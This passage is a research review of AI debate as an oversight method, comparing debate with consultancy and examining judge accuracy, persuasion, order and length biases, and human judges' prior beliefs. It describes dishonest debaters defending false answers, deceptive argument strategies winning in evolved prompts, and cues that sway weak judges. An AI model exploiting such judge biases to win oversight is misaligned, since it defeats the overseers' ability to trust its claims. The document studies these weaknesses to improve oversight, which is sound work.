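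People were also less accurate when they judged weaker debaters. Khan and colleagues tested two, with overall ratings of 79 and −60, compared with 141 for the debater in the main experiment. Accuracy was about the same with both, despite the 139-point gap in their ratings, so ratings based on model judges are evidently an imperfect guide to what persuades people.

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, found a similar relationship by a different method. They kept the model fixed and evolved its instructions for arguing, selecting those that won most often in debates about the same kind of story. In one run, which used a small model and only ten questions, an instruction's Elo rating correlated at 0.89 with judge accuracy on new questions. In another run, instructions based on rational argument led for most of the 20 generations, but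 deceptive ones overtook them in the last two, so a longer run might have produced worse results.

A growing gap in ratings doesn't prove that honest debaters gain more from skill, because equal gains in style can also widen it. In the invented model of style and correctness, the honest side's win rate rose from 76% to 90% when both sides chose from 16 drafts, which is equivalent to its lead growing from about 200 Elo points to about 380. The tournament results could have the same explanation. Debate would still work in that case, but its success would depend on the two sides being evenly matched. By the Elo formula, a dishonest debater whose skill is worth 200 points more than its opponent's would cancel a 200-point advantage for the truth.

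### Why persuasive consultants lower accuracy

The results for consultancy went the other way. As consultants chose from more drafts and won more often, judge accuracy fell. Part of this is simple arithmetic. If a consultant convinces the judge in a share *c* of the cases where it is right and a share *w* of those where it is wrong, and it is right half the time, then

judge accuracy = (*c* + 1 − *w*) / 2.

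The model judge's 54% accuracy therefore means that consultants convinced it only eight percentage points more often when they were right than when they were wrong. If a consultant wins 80% of the time overall, it must win at least 60% of the time when it is wrong, even if it wins every time it is right, so the judge can be at most 70% accurate. If a consultant always wins, the judge is 50% accurate.

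Debate has no such ceiling on accuracy, which can in principle reach 100%. Exactly one side wins each debate, so the average win rate stays at 50% however persuasive both sides become. Because both answers now benefit from general persuasiveness, it no longer counts as evidence for either.

Khan and colleagues also found that choosing among drafts helped consultants more when they argued for wrong answers than for right ones. They suggest that models trained to be helpful and honest already argue well for true answers and can improve more at arguing for false ones. A consultant that usually wins when it is right also has less room to improve in those cases.

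Hackenburg and colleagues made political conversations more persuasive with much the same method that Khan and colleagues used, in which a model picked the most persuasive of a dozen or more drafts. This selection made claims less accurate in the political conversations and verdicts less accurate in the consultancies, neither of which had an opponent, but it made verdicts more accurate when there was an opponent. This is the clearest evidence from these experiments that an opponent changes how persuasiveness affects accuracy. However, the accuracy of a speaker's claims is different from the accuracy of a judge's verdict, and no single experiment measured both kinds of accuracy with and without an opponent.

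### How much the quotations contribute

The quotations may explain much of this result. Khan and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, allowing the speakers only arguments, only quotations, or both. In both debates and consultancies, accuracy was lowest with arguments alone, because a speaker with the wrong answer could lie more easily. It was highest with quotations alone, and adding arguments lowered it, much as arguments had reduced the benefit of excerpts in the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments because debates that include them are more natural for people to read.

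Quotations probably favor the truth because nobody can fake them and the story usually contains more support for the right answer. Stronger debaters used more quotations and invented fewer. When human judges got a debate wrong, the most common cause (67% of cases) was that the correct side had chosen poor quotations. In another 26%, quotations could not easily show that the answer was correct. Of the judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mainly on quotations.

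Quotations can't fully explain why debate helped, because consultants had them too, and the model judge was still 22 points less accurate with consultancy than with debate. An opponent might help by supplying passages that a consultant would leave out, or by explaining what is wrong with the first speaker's argument.

For model judges, having evidence from both sides seems to have mattered more than rebuttal. Debaters wrote at the same time within each round, so neither could answer the other until the second. Yet model judges did best after only one or two rounds, and further rounds made weaker judges less accurate. The human debates suggest that rebuttal has some value, since a quarter of the mistaken verdicts came from judges who had stopped after one round.

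Word limits also protected the judge from a bias toward longer arguments. In a smaller tournament, Khan and colleagues asked debaters for arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words, and GPT-4-Turbo rated the longer ones higher. AI systems gained a similar advantage in political conversations by making more claims. An opponent cancels that advantage only if it is allowed as many words, so a debate without limits could reward whichever side wrote more.

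This evidence supports the view that the result depends on what the judge can check. Judges could rely on the stories, and the researchers had kept only questions that careful readers all answered correctly and found unambiguous. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified evidence, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer was right.

### An easy baseline and reluctant liars

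Assigning consultants the wrong answer half the time makes consultancy look worse than ordinary advice. GPT-4-Turbo answered 92.5% of the questions correctly when it could read the story. If it had reported its own answers, a judge who always believed it would have matched that accuracy, compared with 76% with debate. Debate's lead over consultancy therefore shows that debate helps protect a judge from an adviser that may be dishonest, but not that it would improve on an adviser that is trying to help.

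Models may also be less convincing when they have to defend false answers. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* reported that models do better when they argue for what they already believe, and a model that has read the story can usually recognize when its assigned answer is wrong. Khan and colleagues found that their models often conceded when defending a wrong answer. To make concessions less common, they adjusted the prompts and chose the most plausible wrong answer for each question.

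This reluctance makes judges look better in both protocols. A model that mistook a wrong answer for the right one, or had no tendency toward honesty, might mislead judges more often in consultancy, and perhaps in debate too. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models. Michael and colleagues could not rule out a winning dishonest strategy that their student debaters failed to find.

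The debaters in all of these reading experiments were people or models that are now several generations old. An opponent also helped in most of the more recent experiments, which used other questions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, which used claims about COVID-19 and climate change, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell sharply when consultants defended the wrong side, and it fell less in debates.

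*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used a much stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and gave it no hidden story to quote from. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy left accuracy roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Having an opponent still helped, but judges remained far less accurate than the 88% reached with verified quotations. The questions also differed, so the missing quotations may not be the only reason.

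Hiding the story also gave the model judges in the earlier experiments a reason to rely on the debate. Khan and colleagues tried debate without hidden text on ten general tests of knowledge and reasoning, with GPT-4 as both debater and judge. Debate did worse than GPT-4 answering alone on nine of them.

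## Debates in which the judge can see the evidence

Judging debates between copies of itself could not help GPT-4 much, because it could work out anything the debaters could. A better test uses debaters that are stronger than the judge and gives them all the same material. In 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues ran such a test with nine tasks, 128 questions per task and about five million model calls.

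### Weak judges and visible problems

In three of the nine tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not, much as in the science fiction experiments. In the other six, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Those six covered grade-school mathematics, formal logic, general knowledge, graduate-level science, questions that invite popular misconceptions, and college problems with images. Two copies of Gemini Pro 1.5 debated, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

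Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task but did less well against a judge answering alone. When the article was hidden, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, but all of them did better still when they could read it. On the text questions with nothing hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037), made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and made Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 less accurate. Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn from a debate and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. Judging by those two, debate had a small benefit or none.

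More skilled debaters didn't clearly help either. The correct side had an advantage whichever model was debating, but on tasks where the judge could see the evidence, this advantage didn't grow steadily with the debaters' skill, unlike in the tournament by Khan and colleagues.

The judge's mistakes suggest one reason. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly, 12 on logic puzzles and 12 on questions about misconceptions. In 11 of the puzzle debates, the judge made a logical error of its own. It often failed to recognize a flaw in the winning argument even after the losing debater, which was the same model, had pointed it out. In six of the misconception debates, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater interpreted it to suit its answer.

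In the open versions, a speaker chooses which answer to defend. On the text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, it chose the right answer 84% of the time. Judges who heard only a consultant mostly agreed with it, whether it was right or wrong. Judges who also heard an opponent rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also more of the right ones.

Overall accuracy can hide an improvement in rejecting wrong answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge accepts 95% of a consultant's right answers and rejects 15% of its wrong ones. If the consultant is right 84% of the time, the judge is 82% accurate. A judge who sees a debate over the same answers, and accepts 85% of the right ones and rejects 50% of the wrong ones, is only 79% accurate, despite catching over three times as many wrong answers. The second judge may still be the better source of reward for training a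 model, because rewarding a wrong answer reinforces flawed reasoning, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

### A proposer and a critic

Elasky and colleagues designed their 2026 experiments around this kind of error. A proposer writes a solution, and a critic reads it and decides whether to agree. Both then comment for two rounds, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In consultancy, the proposer defends the same solution without a critic. No model has to defend an answer it would reject, so consultancy is a fairer baseline than in the earlier experiments.

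One task consisted of 976 competitive-programming problems, where a solution counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. The other was ARC-AGI-2, a set of 120 puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and produces the exact output grid for a new input grid. The table gives the judge's macro-F1 and the share of problems that each model solved alone.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Solved alone (debater / judge) | Consultancy | Debate | Gain in points |
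|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 74% / 65% | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 63% / 13% | 0.766 | 0.906 | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% / 29% | 0.615 | 0.773 | 15.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 68% / 59% | 0.777 | 0.791 | 1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 65% / 52% | 0.741 | 0.739 | −0.2 |

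The gains in the last two rows are not statistically significant, though the experiment could have missed a real gain of up to three to five points.

Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for correct solutions and one for incorrect ones. Each is

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + errors),

where hits are the solutions of that kind that the judge labels correctly, and errors are all of the judge's wrong verdicts. Out of every 100 of Claude Opus 4.6's puzzle solutions, about 60 were correct and 40 were not. In consultancies, the judge approved 58 of the correct ones but rejected only 12 of the incorrect ones, for a total of 30 errors. Its F1 was 116/146, or 0.79, on correct solutions and 24/54, or 0.44, on incorrect ones. In debates, it approved nearly all the correct solutions and rejected 21 of the incorrect ones, which raised the two scores to 0.86 and 0.69.

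Accuracy rose from 70% to 81% in the same comparison. But most of the solutions were correct, so accuracy as a measure favors consultancy, which makes judges more inclined to approve.

A reader of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about these experiments by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, pointed out that macro-F1 is biased too, because it favors balanced verdicts even if they are guesses. If half of all solutions are correct, a judge who approves half of them at random scores 0.50, while one who approves 90% at random scores about 0.40. Elasky and colleagues replied that if the larger Qwen judge had guessed at random with the same approval rates, its scores in debate and consultancy would have differed by only about one point, instead of 14. Plain accuracy also rose by 8 to 11 points on the three successful pairings, so this bias doesn't account for the result.

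### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the critic can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones better than the judge can when it sees only the solution, and the judge checks the critic's objection instead of just summarizing what the critic said.

The critics had a clear lead over the judge in the three successful pairings and almost no lead in the other two. Every critic was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that alone wasn't enough for a pairing to succeed.

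To find out whether judges checked the critic's claims, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read transcripts and record whether the judge had done work of its own, such as tracing a program step by step. The three successful judges did so in at least 91% of their correct verdicts in debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of its correct verdicts in consultancies but only 31% in debates. The smallest Qwen judge did so in 67% of its correct verdicts in consultancies and 53% in debates.

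One of the programming problems is to construct a tree with a given number of nodes and a given total of subtree sizes. The proposer's program accepted totals that no tree can have. Without a critic, the larger Qwen judge reran the examples from the problem statement and approved the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out that a tree with *n* nodes has a total of at least 2*n* − 1. The judge rederived this limit, then wrote a three-node example on which the program failed.

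On another problem, the critic correctly warned the gpt-oss judge that the program gave the wrong output when the input was zero. The judge wrote out a table in which the program handled zero as a special case, although no line of the code did this. It then approved the program with 99% confidence.

Even the successful judges may not have checked the critic's claims much. Their macro-F1 in debates came within three points of the critic's own, as it would have if they had simply copied the critic. According to the post, the larger Qwen judge's recall, the share of cases it labeled correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Part of that drop must occur because critics make their mistakes on harder questions. But Elasky and colleagues write that the judge is probably "just rubber stamping" the critic, and nobody checked Claude Opus's reading of the transcripts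 against a human one. The evidence that the critic must know more than the judge is therefore stronger than the evidence that the judge must verify the critic's claims.

A judge who copies the critic is useful only if the critic is honest, and these critics had no reason to mislead. The same reader said that the design "just sounds like a scaffolded grader" and that oversight research needs to test opponents who are trying to win. Elasky and colleagues agree that their debates were not adversarial. The instructions in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by contrast, forbade debaters to concede.

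### How much depends on the baseline

The size of the gain also depended on how weak the judge was. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the larger Qwen judge with a model as strong as the debaters, the gain on code fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. When they kept the original judge but simplified its instructions, the gain fell to 7.3. With both changes, it was 1.9 points and no longer significant. The gain shrank because the consultancy scores rose, while the debate scores stayed between 0.833 and 0.847.

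Under the original instructions, the judge had to distrust the proposer's defense and construct its own test, which sometimes led it to invent bugs. In one debate, both debaters rightly said that a program was correct. The judge ruled that the program would overwrite the last item in a list, even though the line above the one it quoted prevented this.

Consultancy can also make a judge do worse than it would with no help. On mathematics problems that Elasky and colleagues added later, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution, 0.682 with consultancy and 0.746 with debate. The proposer's defense had misled the judge, and the critic in the debate only offset that harm. On the same problems, however, the larger Qwen judge gained from debate, scoring 0.690 compared with 0.641 for the solution alone.

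Rebuttals did not improve the verdicts, since judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement did as well as those who read the whole debate. On the three successful pairings, the two groups' verdicts matched 94% to 99% of the time. Kenton and colleagues had also found no significant difference between one round and three. A counterexample to a program may need no follow-up, because the judge can test it immediately. These results are weaker evidence about disputes that debaters have to narrow down over many rounds, or about debaters who have learned through training to use a rebuttal well.

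Errors in the answer key can make debate look harmful. In earlier experiments by Elasky and Nakasako on the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, judges appeared to approve 90% of wrong programs after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. This was largely because 646 of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks had unclear instructions or faulty tests. One task asked for a series of dates that included both the first and last day. January 1 to January 10 should therefore give ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters produced ten and the judge rightly approved, but the benchmark counted the verdict as an error.

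Five pairings are too few to establish the two-part condition, and Elasky and colleagues call it a hypothesis. Both parts held on three pairings and both failed on two, so the results can't show whether either part would be enough alone. The debaters and judge also came from the same model family in every pairing. A critic from another family might notice errors that models in the judge's family overlook, but the judge might find its arguments harder to follow. Still, the condition fits the older idea that an answer must be demonstrable to people who don't yet have it, and researchers can check whether the condition is met before a debate by measuring how well the critic and the judge each classify solutions on their own.

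### Order and length

A judge who can't tell which side is right may respond to cues instead. Answer order is one of the easiest cues to test, because researchers can swap the answers and see whether the verdict changes. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (*Reliability without Validity*, 2026) tested 21 model judges on pairs of chatbot answers, showing each pair in both orders. An unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost exactly even, while Qwen 3 8B chose one position 69% of the time. Newer models were generally less biased, but GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, still chose one position 58% of the time.

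Repeating a question doesn't reveal this bias. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were the two most biased judges, yet they gave almost identical verdicts when Norman and colleagues ran them again.

The order in which two answers are presented matters most when they are close in quality, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). This is a concern for debates between copies of one model, because their speeches are likely to be equally polished. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 favored whichever side spoke last, and Kenton and colleagues found that judges often had a stronger position bias in debates than in other protocols. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reports a similar bias in human judges and GPT-4-Turbo. Experimenters can randomize the order so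 that neither side benefits on average, but the bias still causes errors in individual debates.

The evidence on length is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in two answers' lengths and the verdict (below 0.011 for every judge), although they tested only one set of judging instructions. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports larger effects that vary by model. When one answer contained added filler, three judges tended to prefer it, Claude leaned toward the shorter answer, and GPT-4o had almost no preference. All of them usually preferred a longer answer if it was more complete. The two results may be compatible, because ordinary answers that differ in length also differ in content, while adding filler changes only the length. The filler test is closer to what a debater would do to exploit a judge.

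### Persuading a model to decide a legal case

An advocate's skill is harder to separate from the substance of an argument than the argument's order or length is. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) studied advocates' skill using 15 real appeals on which the human judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates, writing arguments of up to 300 words for both sides. Twenty model judges, some the same model with different reasoning settings, then read the facts and one argument from each side and decided who should win.

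Suttle and Lillis assigned the advocates to sides at random, so an advocate whose skill made no difference should win about half the time. They measured a judge's persuadability for each pair of advocates as

|wins for advocate 1 − wins for advocate 2| / (2 × number of trials).

Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger advocate in each pair won between 58% and 70% of the time, depending on the judge. In the most unequal pair, the stronger advocate won between 63% and 91% of the time.

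Suttle and Lillis gave the advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case to test whether stronger advocates won through legal substance or through form. The summary should have helped weaker advocates catch up if they had lost because they missed good legal points, but made little difference if they had lost because they wrote less convincingly. Persuadability fell for 14 of the 20 judges, but not significantly for any of them.

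In a more direct test, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argued against a copy of itself, and only one side had the summary. That side won more often in all eight combinations of advocate and judge, with win rates between 51% and 68%. Legal substance therefore seems to have a small effect, though the summary may also have improved how the arguments read.

Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on only 100, barely more than chance. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the model judges did. The model judges also consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate rated it lowest. The model judges may be responding to something the graduates didn't value, but this is hard to tell when the graduates agreed so little with each other.

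A judge can rank low on persuadability without forming its own assessment of a case. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning ranked among the least persuadable judges, but it changed its verdict 58% of the time when Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties, and 82% of the time when they gave it only an argument against its original decision. It seems to have been easy to persuade but unable to tell which of two arguments was better. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its verdict only 11% of the time when the order was reversed, and at most 11% of the time when it was given only one side's argument, so it probably did form its own assessment.

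None of these figures is an error rate. The appeal judges had disagreed, so there is no agreed correct answer, and the law may allow either outcome. Judges are also supposed to respond to arguments. If one advocate finds a relevant statute that the other misses, a good judge will favor the first more often, which raises the persuadability score.

Even if every case had a right answer, a judge's persuadability would only partly indicate their accuracy. An advocate who won 90% of all cases while arguing the right side in half of them would limit the judge to 60% accuracy at most, as a persuasive consultant would. But a judge with a persuadability of zero could be right every time, wrong every time or guessing at random.

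Reversing the order comes closer to measuring error. If a case has a right answer and the winner changes with the order, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. Assuming every case has a right answer, at least 29% of GPT-5-nano's verdicts in this test were wrong, and at least 6% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The true rates could be higher, because a judge can also give the same wrong verdict in both orders. To measure those errors, researchers would have to repeat the experiment on cases where the law clearly favors one side.

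## Human judges, rhetorical style and prior beliefs

Liu and colleagues used four short detective stories to measure how much a speaker's style sways human judges. Unlike disputed legal appeals, the stories have agreed answers, so the experimenters knew which verdict was right.

### Detective stories with one side rewritten

In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Liu and colleagues picked the innocent suspect whom earlier readers of the story had most often thought guilty, which made the wrong answer tempting. Each model spoke three times, first to lay out favorable facts, then to argue for its accusation, and finally to rebut the other model. Both models had instructions not to invent evidence. The judges read the debate but not the story.

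Liu and colleagues made one plain debate per story, then had a model rewrite one side's argument and rebuttal in one of four styles: repeatedly citing facts from the opening speeches, using common fallacies, using professional-sounding terms, or being wordy. The model applied each style equally often to the side accusing the culprit and to the other side, producing 64 rewritten debates. Each of the 369 participants judged a single debate and earned an extra 50 cents for choosing correctly.

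The side that spoke first won 66.9% of verdicts when it had the rewritten speeches and 49.7% when its opponent had them. Half of that gap, 8.6 percentage points, is the average shift toward the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points. Only about 75 people judged debates in each style, and none of the four estimates was statistically significant, so the experiment can't show which styles work.

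The plain debates don't fit this pattern neatly. The first speaker won 70.8% of verdicts in them, compared with 66.9% with rewritten speeches. This would suggest that style helped only the second speaker, but only 72 people judged plain debates, so the small difference could easily be chance.

### Selected rewrites and an opponent who could not adapt

Liu and colleagues had screened the rewrites on six model judges, keeping only those that moved at least one judge toward the rewritten side and none away from it. The 8.6 points therefore probably overstate the effect of an average rewrite. They may also understate what training could achieve, because a debater in training can try far more variations. The result also shows that rewrites chosen for their effect on models can sway people, even though models and people respond differently to some features of arguments on ChangeMyView.

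The opponent's speeches were the same as in the plain debate. They answered the other side's case but never pointed out a fallacy or explained the jargon in ordinary words. Someone who thinks truth has an advantage can fairly object that a real opponent would have done so. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether cues still sway verdicts after an opponent challenges them directly. The wordy speeches also gave an extra supporting reason, so some judges may have responded to that reason rather than to the length.

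Judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an advantage for the first speaker, but they never swapped the order within a story. The correct side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. Among the judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the first pair of stories and 51% and 29% in the second. The difference could also arise if the first pair was easier. Some experiments with model judges have found an advantage for the side that speaks last, which is another reason to repeat this experiment with the order reversed.

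Judges were right just over half the time in both plain and rewritten debates. Rewriting didn't change average accuracy because it helped the right side as often as the wrong one. Nobody asked the judges what they believed before the debate, so the experiment can't show whether debate itself helped them.

### Clues and suspicions

In one story, judges could rely on physical evidence instead of style. A guest stole a diamond necklace, and her pointed heels left marks in the carpet. The innocent suspect was a colonel whose coat had large pockets. Of the 34 judges who relied mainly on physical evidence, 29 chose the right suspect. Of the other 16 who explained their verdicts, only four did, and many of the 16 reasoned that the colonel could have hidden the necklace in his pockets.

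This doesn't prove that looking for physical evidence makes judges more accurate, since anyone who had settled on the right guest would mention the heel marks. In a story about a missing quarterback, judges who relied on physical evidence were right slightly less often than the rest (12 of 19, compared with 31 of 41).

After giving their verdicts, only 30% of judges correctly identified the rewritten side, and 11% identified the style. In plain debates, which contained no bias, 49% still reported it, compared with 55% in rewritten debates. Judges who identified the rewritten side had chosen it 48% of the time, while the others had chosen it 63% of the time. The first group may have resisted the style because they noticed it, or called the side biased because they had already rejected it. They were no more accurate than the others about who committed the crime.

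Confident and experienced judges were not reliable either. Judges who gave the two highest confidence ratings were right less than half the time. Those who said they knew detective stories well were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who said they didn't. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that cues matter less when people think harder, but thinking harder may not help a judge who lacks the facts needed to settle the case.

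### Believers and skeptics

Judges bring prior beliefs to a debate. Voters on Debate.org mostly gave their points to the side they already agreed with, but nobody checked which side was right. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* measured how judges' prior beliefs affected their verdicts on claims that scientific papers had confirmed or refuted.

From 650 candidates, Rahman and colleagues recruited 34 people who accepted mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 who were skeptical of them. They judged whether claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block germs less well than surgical masks. In debates, one copy of GPT-4o argued that the claim was true and another argued that it was false. They cited sources over three rounds, and the judge could question them. In consultancies, a single copy argued for one answer, which was correct in about half of the sessions.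 The table gives judge accuracy before and after 448 sessions of each kind. Only model judges assessed the claims about climate change.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream judges and skeptics. Rahman and colleagues highlight debate's advantage over consultancy, which was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for skeptics, though the 4.7-point difference isn't statistically significant. The advantage was larger among mainstream judges because consultancy misled them.

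Consultants, who argued without an opponent, were considerably more persuasive when they were right. Judges who started with the wrong answer switched in 75% of sessions when the consultant argued for the right one. Judges who started with the right answer still switched in 51% of sessions when the consultant argued for the wrong one.

The experiment provides weaker evidence about stubborn false beliefs than its recruitment of skeptics suggests. Skeptics started out almost as accurate as mainstream judges, so their general views hardly affected their accuracy on specific claims. Judges' confidence in their specific answers is more informative. Among judges who started out wrong, debate corrected 61.5% of those with low confidence, 50% with moderate confidence and 33.3% with high confidence.

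Trouche and colleagues found no such pattern with the puzzle about Paul and Linda, where confident people with the wrong answer changed their minds as often as less confident ones. A reader can check the solution to a puzzle step by step, whereas someone judging a claim about masks has to decide which cited evidence to trust, so their prior beliefs can affect the judgment more.

Debate also improved judges' estimates of how likely they were to be right. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower scores are better, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so their estimates after consultancies were worse than always saying 50%.

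GPT-4o judged debates more accurately when it took on a persona with a particular background and set of beliefs about COVID-19. It was right in 78.5% of debates when the debaters knew about the persona, 77.3% when they didn't, and 69.8% when it had no persona. But with or without a persona, it agreed with human judges on the same claims only about two-thirds of the time. A persona may therefore improve a model's accuracy without making the model a good substitute for the person it imitates.

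### When the judge knows what the model thinks

People usually consult a model because they expect it to be right, and that expectation is a prior belief. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested judges who knew that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time."

In the first of two experiments, 192 people answered four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. They could question GPT-3.5, which had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model. If they had adopted its original answers, they would have been right 75% of the time.

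Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, which resembles a debate without rebuttals. This did not significantly raise their overall accuracy, but it made them more cautious. On average, they multiplied the odds they gave to the model's answer by about three, compared with about five in the other group. They were also more accurate than the other group on the questions the model had got wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this last comparison, but it fits the finding that model judges reject more of a speaker's wrong answers when they also hear an opponent.

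The second experiment gave people much more opportunity to check GPT-4's answers. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, then searched the web for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research. The freelancers' accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it, and GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Experts thought only about 40% of the listed questions would be useful to a layperson.

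People became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened in a later group that earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people raised their confidence whenever they confirmed any part of the model's reasoning, although a wrong answer can come with many true statements. Ten people who searched without seeing GPT-4's answer were right 73% of the time, and two of them did better than all 106 people who had seen it.

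These experiments did not test full debates, but they bear on which protocol to choose. A judge who sees a proposer defend its own solution knows which answer the model gave, and may start out trusting it. If experimenters assign the sides instead, the judge has no direct way of knowing which answer the model would have given. Recchia and colleagues warn that even a judge who can only guess the model's answer may be biased toward it.

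### A gain that starts below chance

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* covered less familiar topics than COVID-19, including mirror-image molecules and supersonic aircraft. Carro and colleagues first asked people about a general belief, such as whether anyone had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They then asked about a specific claim, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them and then lost interest. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the specific claim for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn.

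Of the 507 people in the experiments, 92 judged a debate alone and answered the same question before and after it. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Accuracy did not improve among the 80 people who questioned a consultant.

The debate judges' initial accuracy was 41.3%, which is worse than chance. This was partly by design, because Carro and colleagues made sure that about half the judges held the false general belief and wrote each false specific claim to fit it. Judges with the false belief were initially right only 20% of the time.

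The low starting accuracy makes the gain harder to interpret. If the debate had confused everyone so much that they guessed at random, accuracy would still have risen by 8.7 points, more than half of the 16.3-point gain. The final accuracy is also not far above chance. Of 92 people, 53 were right, and random guessing would produce at least that many correct answers about 9% of the time. The consultancy judges started near 50%, so random guessing could not have improved their score in this way.

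The individual changes of mind are better evidence that debate helped. In debates, 19 of the 54 judges who started out wrong switched (35%), compared with four of the 38 who started out right (11%). If judges had switched at random, the two rates would have been about the same. In consultancy the rates were similar, with 16 of 39 wrong judges switching (41%) and 18 of 41 right ones (44%).

Judges with the false general belief improved the most, from 20% to 44.4% accuracy, but this was still below the 50% expected from guessing. Those with the true belief went from 61.7% to 70.2%. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a related claim. Their accuracy was 58.4%, which was not significantly better than chance, compared with 50.6% for the claims they had answered beforehand.

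Deferring to a model is again a much harder baseline for debate to beat. Gemini 3 Flash answered 93% of these questions correctly without a debate, so a person who accepted its answers would have been far more accurate than one who judged a debate. Deference works only if the model is honest, but the gap means that these debates conveyed only a small part of what a capable model knew.

### Voting and discussion

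Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. They sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and took each group's majority vote. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With more weight given to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

These were the largest gains in the experiment, but much of the improvement again came from the groups' low initial accuracy, because voting had amplified the judges' false beliefs. After the debates, the groups were about as accurate as the individual judges in another part of the experiment, who reached 63%.

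Those individual judges then discussed the debate in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy barely changed, from 63% to 62.2%, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71 on a scale of 0 to 100. Discussion had greatly improved accuracy on logic puzzles, where one member could demonstrate the answer to the others. Here the members had all read the same debate, and probably none could demonstrate which claim about aviation history was true. People who discussed the debate with two language models also gained too little to rule out chance.

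Weighting votes by confidence makes sense only if confident judges are more often right. They were in this experiment, where judges with a confidence of at least 75 after the debate were right 74% of the time. But the most confident judges of the detective stories were wrong more than half the time. Experimenters therefore need to check how confidence relates to accuracy on each kind of question before they weight votes by it.

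### Model judges and their panels

The same debates had mixed effects on model judges. The table shows their accuracy when the researchers gave them no beliefs to adopt.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

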